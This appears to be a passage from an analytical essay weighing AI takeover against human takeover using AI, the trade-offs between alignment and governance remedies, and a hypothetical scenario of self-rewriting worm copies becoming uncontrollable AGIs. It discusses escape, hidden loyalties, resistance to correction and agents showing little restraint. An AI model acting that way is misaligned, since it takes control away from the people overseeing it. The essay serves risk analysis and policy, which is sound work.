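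People who rank an uncontrolled AGI first care more about what anyone could do afterwards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that misuse depends heavily on social conditions, such as who has access to AI, what they want and who is watching them. Those conditions make little difference if an AI that can disempower humanity is loose and aims to do so, because nobody can restrain it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung aren't reassured by the uncertainty about such an AI's goals, and compare the situation to learning that superintelligent aliens with the power to enslave or destroy humanity are on their way to Earth. The aliens might be friendly, but people need very specific conditions to live well, and most possible goals would not preserve those conditions.

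This argument assumes that the AI is already strong enough to win, which no experiment has come close to showing. It also can't show that *only* an uncontrolled AGI permanently threatens everyone, because a human ruler with loyal AI might stay in power for an extremely long time too.

### Whether rule by a human would be worse

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He makes the case in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), which he calls a rough research note. He starts with how humans and AIs get their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers reward AIs for being helpful and kind, and can watch them much more closely than society can watch a person.

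However, most people and perhaps most AIs would never seize power, so the comparison has to be between those that would. Davidson uses a graph to show that this can reverse the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we score everyone's values on a scale where higher is better. AIs average 70 and humans 50. The scores follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 30 for AIs, because their values are so hard to predict, and 10 for humans. Anyone who scores below 40 would seize power if they could. In both groups, 40 is one standard deviation below the average, and the members of a bell curve below that point average about 1.5 standard deviations below the middle:

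AIs that seize power: 70 − 1.525 × 30 ≈ 24

Humans who seize power: 50 − 1.525 × 10 ≈ 35

The AIs are better on average, but the ones that take over are worse than the humans who do. But this result is sensitive to the spread. If the standard deviation for humans were 25, the humans below 40 would average about 23, slightly worse than the AIs that take over.

Davidson doubts that a simple cut-off is the right model. Whether an AI seizes power may depend less on how good its aims are than on whether it respects the law and accepts correction. An AI might seize power to end poverty, for example. That would show that training had failed to make the AI cooperative, but it would be weaker evidence that its aims were terrible. Humans also vary a great deal, and those who seize power are more likely than most to be narcissistic or callous. Some are sadistic or vengeful, traits Davidson thinks are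 less likely in an AI. But a ruler who felt completely secure would have less reason to mistreat people.

His main doubt about his own argument is that developers may come to train AIs mostly on automated tasks that reward getting things done, with only a little training in kindness. An AI trained this way might fill the future with efficient activity that is worth nothing to people.

Commenters on the forum version, *Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover*, responded to this point. One argued that AIs trained by trial and error routinely learn goals their trainers didn't intend. Another said that a chatbot's niceness is part of a character it plays, which a different prompt can change. A third cited experiments with games, noting that the models had nothing to gain or lose. In one, GPT-3.5 cooperated about 65% of the time, compared with 37% for people. In another, groups of Claude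 3.5 Sonnet agents learned to cooperate, while groups of GPT-4o agents ended up refusing to help one another.

The Hugging Face attack is a more realistic test, though OpenAI had switched off some safeguards. Davidson wrote his essay before the attack. The agents showed little restraint, which counts against his expectation that more capable systems will behave well.

The commenters also disagreed about permanence. One argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to end in extinction, because almost no competent person wants everyone dead and even tyrants want people around to love or fear them. A critic replied that past conquerors spared people partly because they needed their help, but a ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need anyone and might replace his subjects with AIs whose company he preferred. The first commenter answered that things could still change as long as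 some people survived under a tyrant, whereas extinction would end that chance.

That last point seems right, and it is the best reason to think an AI takeover would be worse. It is much weaker if the AI would keep people alive and treat them decently. It also doesn't apply to a ruler who tortured people indefinitely, an outcome one commenter considered worse than extinction. The comparison of values is too uncertain to favour either side, because the result depends on how future developers train their systems and on which person seizes power.

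### How remedies work against each other

Some precautions make a takeover by AI less likely but a takeover by people using AI more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that anyone who wants to seize power with an AGI needs one that reliably carries out long plans, and that many alignment techniques are meant to provide this reliability. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers teaches it to be helpful, but the same method can make it helpful to a dictator. *Representation engineering*, which alters a model's internal activity directly, can make a model more honest or less honest.

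How easily people can misuse these techniques depends on their access to the model. Anyone who can chat with it can try a *jailbreak*, a prompt that gets around its refusals. Retraining requires a service that allows it, and representation engineering requires access to the model's internal workings. The developer and anyone else who has the weights can do all three.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that better alignment cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 10% to 4% but raises the chance of a human takeover from 3% to 6%. The total chance of a takeover falls from 13% to 10%, so the research is worth doing if the two are equally bad. It would do net harm only if a human takeover were more than twice as bad as an AI takeover, because the chance of an AI takeover falls by twice as much as the chance of a human one rises. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung likewise think that alignment research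 may still be worth doing even if it inevitably makes misuse more likely.

Other remedies conflict as well:

| Remedy | Misuse by many people | Misuse by a few people | Self-directed AGI | Unoriginal spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict access to the strongest models | Lowers the risk | Raises it | Lowers it | Mixed |
| Publish the weights | Raises it | Lowers it | Raises it | Mixed |
| Build AI that obeys whoever operates it | Raises it | Raises it | Lowers it | Little effect |
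| Build AI with firm values of its own | Lowers it | Lowers it | Raises it if the values are wrong | Little effect |

Restricting access to AI models has mixed effects on the spread of unoriginal systems. It leaves self-copying software with fewer good models to run on, but it also pushes more institutions towards the same few suppliers. Making AIs obedient or giving them firm values would do little about the gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, because that scenario doesn't require anyone to ask an AI to do something wrong.

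A developer can publish a model's weights later but can never recall them, which is a good reason to wait when the model's dangers are unclear. But while everyone else waits, the people who already have the model extend their lead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that open weights also help independent researchers with little money to study safety.

One compromise is to give early access to many institutions that don't answer to one another, such as universities, hospitals, courts and parliaments. If 50 of them held the weights and each had an independent 1% chance of a leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. Letting them use the model on the developer's servers avoids most of that danger, but then the developer can cut them off. A law guaranteeing their access would help prevent that, as long as the government obeyed it.

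Obedience raises a similar problem. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung distinguish *static* alignment, in which an AI's goals match people's present wishes, from *dynamic* alignment, in which its goals change with those wishes. Dynamic alignment lets an AI's makers fix a bad goal once they discover it, but it also lets them, or whoever takes over the company, give the AI a worse one. An AI with fixed values might refuse to help with a coup no matter who asked, but it might also resist correction if its makers had got those values slightly wrong.

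It may help to separate refusing a request from resisting human control. An AI could decline to help rig an election but still let people switch it off or retrain it. A would-be dictator could then retrain it to help him, so retraining would need the consent of several bodies he doesn't control. This wouldn't remove the danger, but courts and legislatures have long experience of dividing power between people who don't trust one another.

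### Measures with fewer conflicts

Some measures reduce one risk without increasing the others. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung look for such "uniform improvements" mainly in how society governs AI. They suggest slowing the race between developers, making companies liable for the harm their AI does, having outsiders assess risks before release, and requiring companies that rent out computing power to identify their customers. They also suggest a technical measure, which is to give AI goals with clear limits. An AI that has to translate a set of letters by Friday has less use for enormous power than one that has to maximise profits for ever. Limiting an AI's goals also needn't make it more useful to a tyrant.

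The Delphi study gives some support to slowing the race. Experts thought cost-effective efforts would cut the chance that competition between developers causes a catastrophe from 16.6% to about 7%, one of the largest reductions in the study. Saeri and colleagues caution that the large reduction may mean the problem is easier to solve, or only that the high starting estimate left more room for a reduction.

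Outside audits could help with all three scenarios. An auditor can check whether a model's safeguards stop criminals, whether it secretly serves its maker, whether it tries to escape and whether it makes the same mistake for every customer. But testing a model's answers isn't enough to find a hidden loyalty, so auditors also need to see how the developer trained it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung want assessments to cover misuse by designers and by thieves who steal the weights, as well as by ordinary users. The experts in the Delphi study gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI most of the responsibility for reducing the risks. But these groups are also the best placed to use AI to seize power, so governments need outside scrutiny too.

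Hardening networks hinders criminals, worms and escaped AGIs, since all of them need a way in. It could mean fixing known weaknesses quickly, dividing a network into sections and keeping essential equipment off the internet. These steps also limit the damage when a shared model fails. They offer less protection against a leader who gives orders to machines he already controls.

Variety among models makes it harder for one fault, or one company's hidden loyalty, to reach every institution. The models have to differ in practice, because systems from separate companies often make the same mistakes. But variety also helps criminals, who need only the model with the weakest safeguards. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a dangerous model with faulty safeguards, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of them will. So a policy that encourages more developers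 should also set minimum safeguards for all of them.

### One chain through all three scenarios

A single disaster could involve all three scenarios. Suppose that most of a country's hospitals, banks and power companies use the same model to manage their computers, and have laid off most of the staff who used to do it. The model makes the same small mistake in every network. A blackmailer targets one hospital with a worm that runs on an open-weight model and exploits the mistake, and the worm spreads far beyond that hospital.

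Clean-ups miss the copies that are best at hiding. Some of these rewrite their own instructions and switch to stronger open-weight models as those are released. After a few years, these copies are AGIs that people keep failing to remove. The government declares an emergency. It bans private use of powerful models and puts one company's AI in charge of the country's networks, and later of its police and army. The AI removes most of the copies, but the president keeps his emergency powers and cancels the next election.

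As with any detailed story, the whole sequence is unlikely. If the first outbreak had a 30% chance, and each of the next two stages had a 10% chance of following from the one before, the full sequence would have a 0.3% chance. Halving all three chances would cut this to an eighth, or about 0.04%. A second model and some experienced staff could have kept the first outbreak small. Quicker repairs could have removed the copies before they changed.

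The last stage is harder to prevent, because the emergency measures do some good. Banning private use of strong models makes it harder for the copies to upgrade, but leaves the government and its supplier with the only powerful AI in the country. The president would have found it harder to keep control once the worm was gone if the ban and the emergency powers had expired after 90 days unless parliament renewed them, and if parliament had had its own technical advisers and a different AI supplier.
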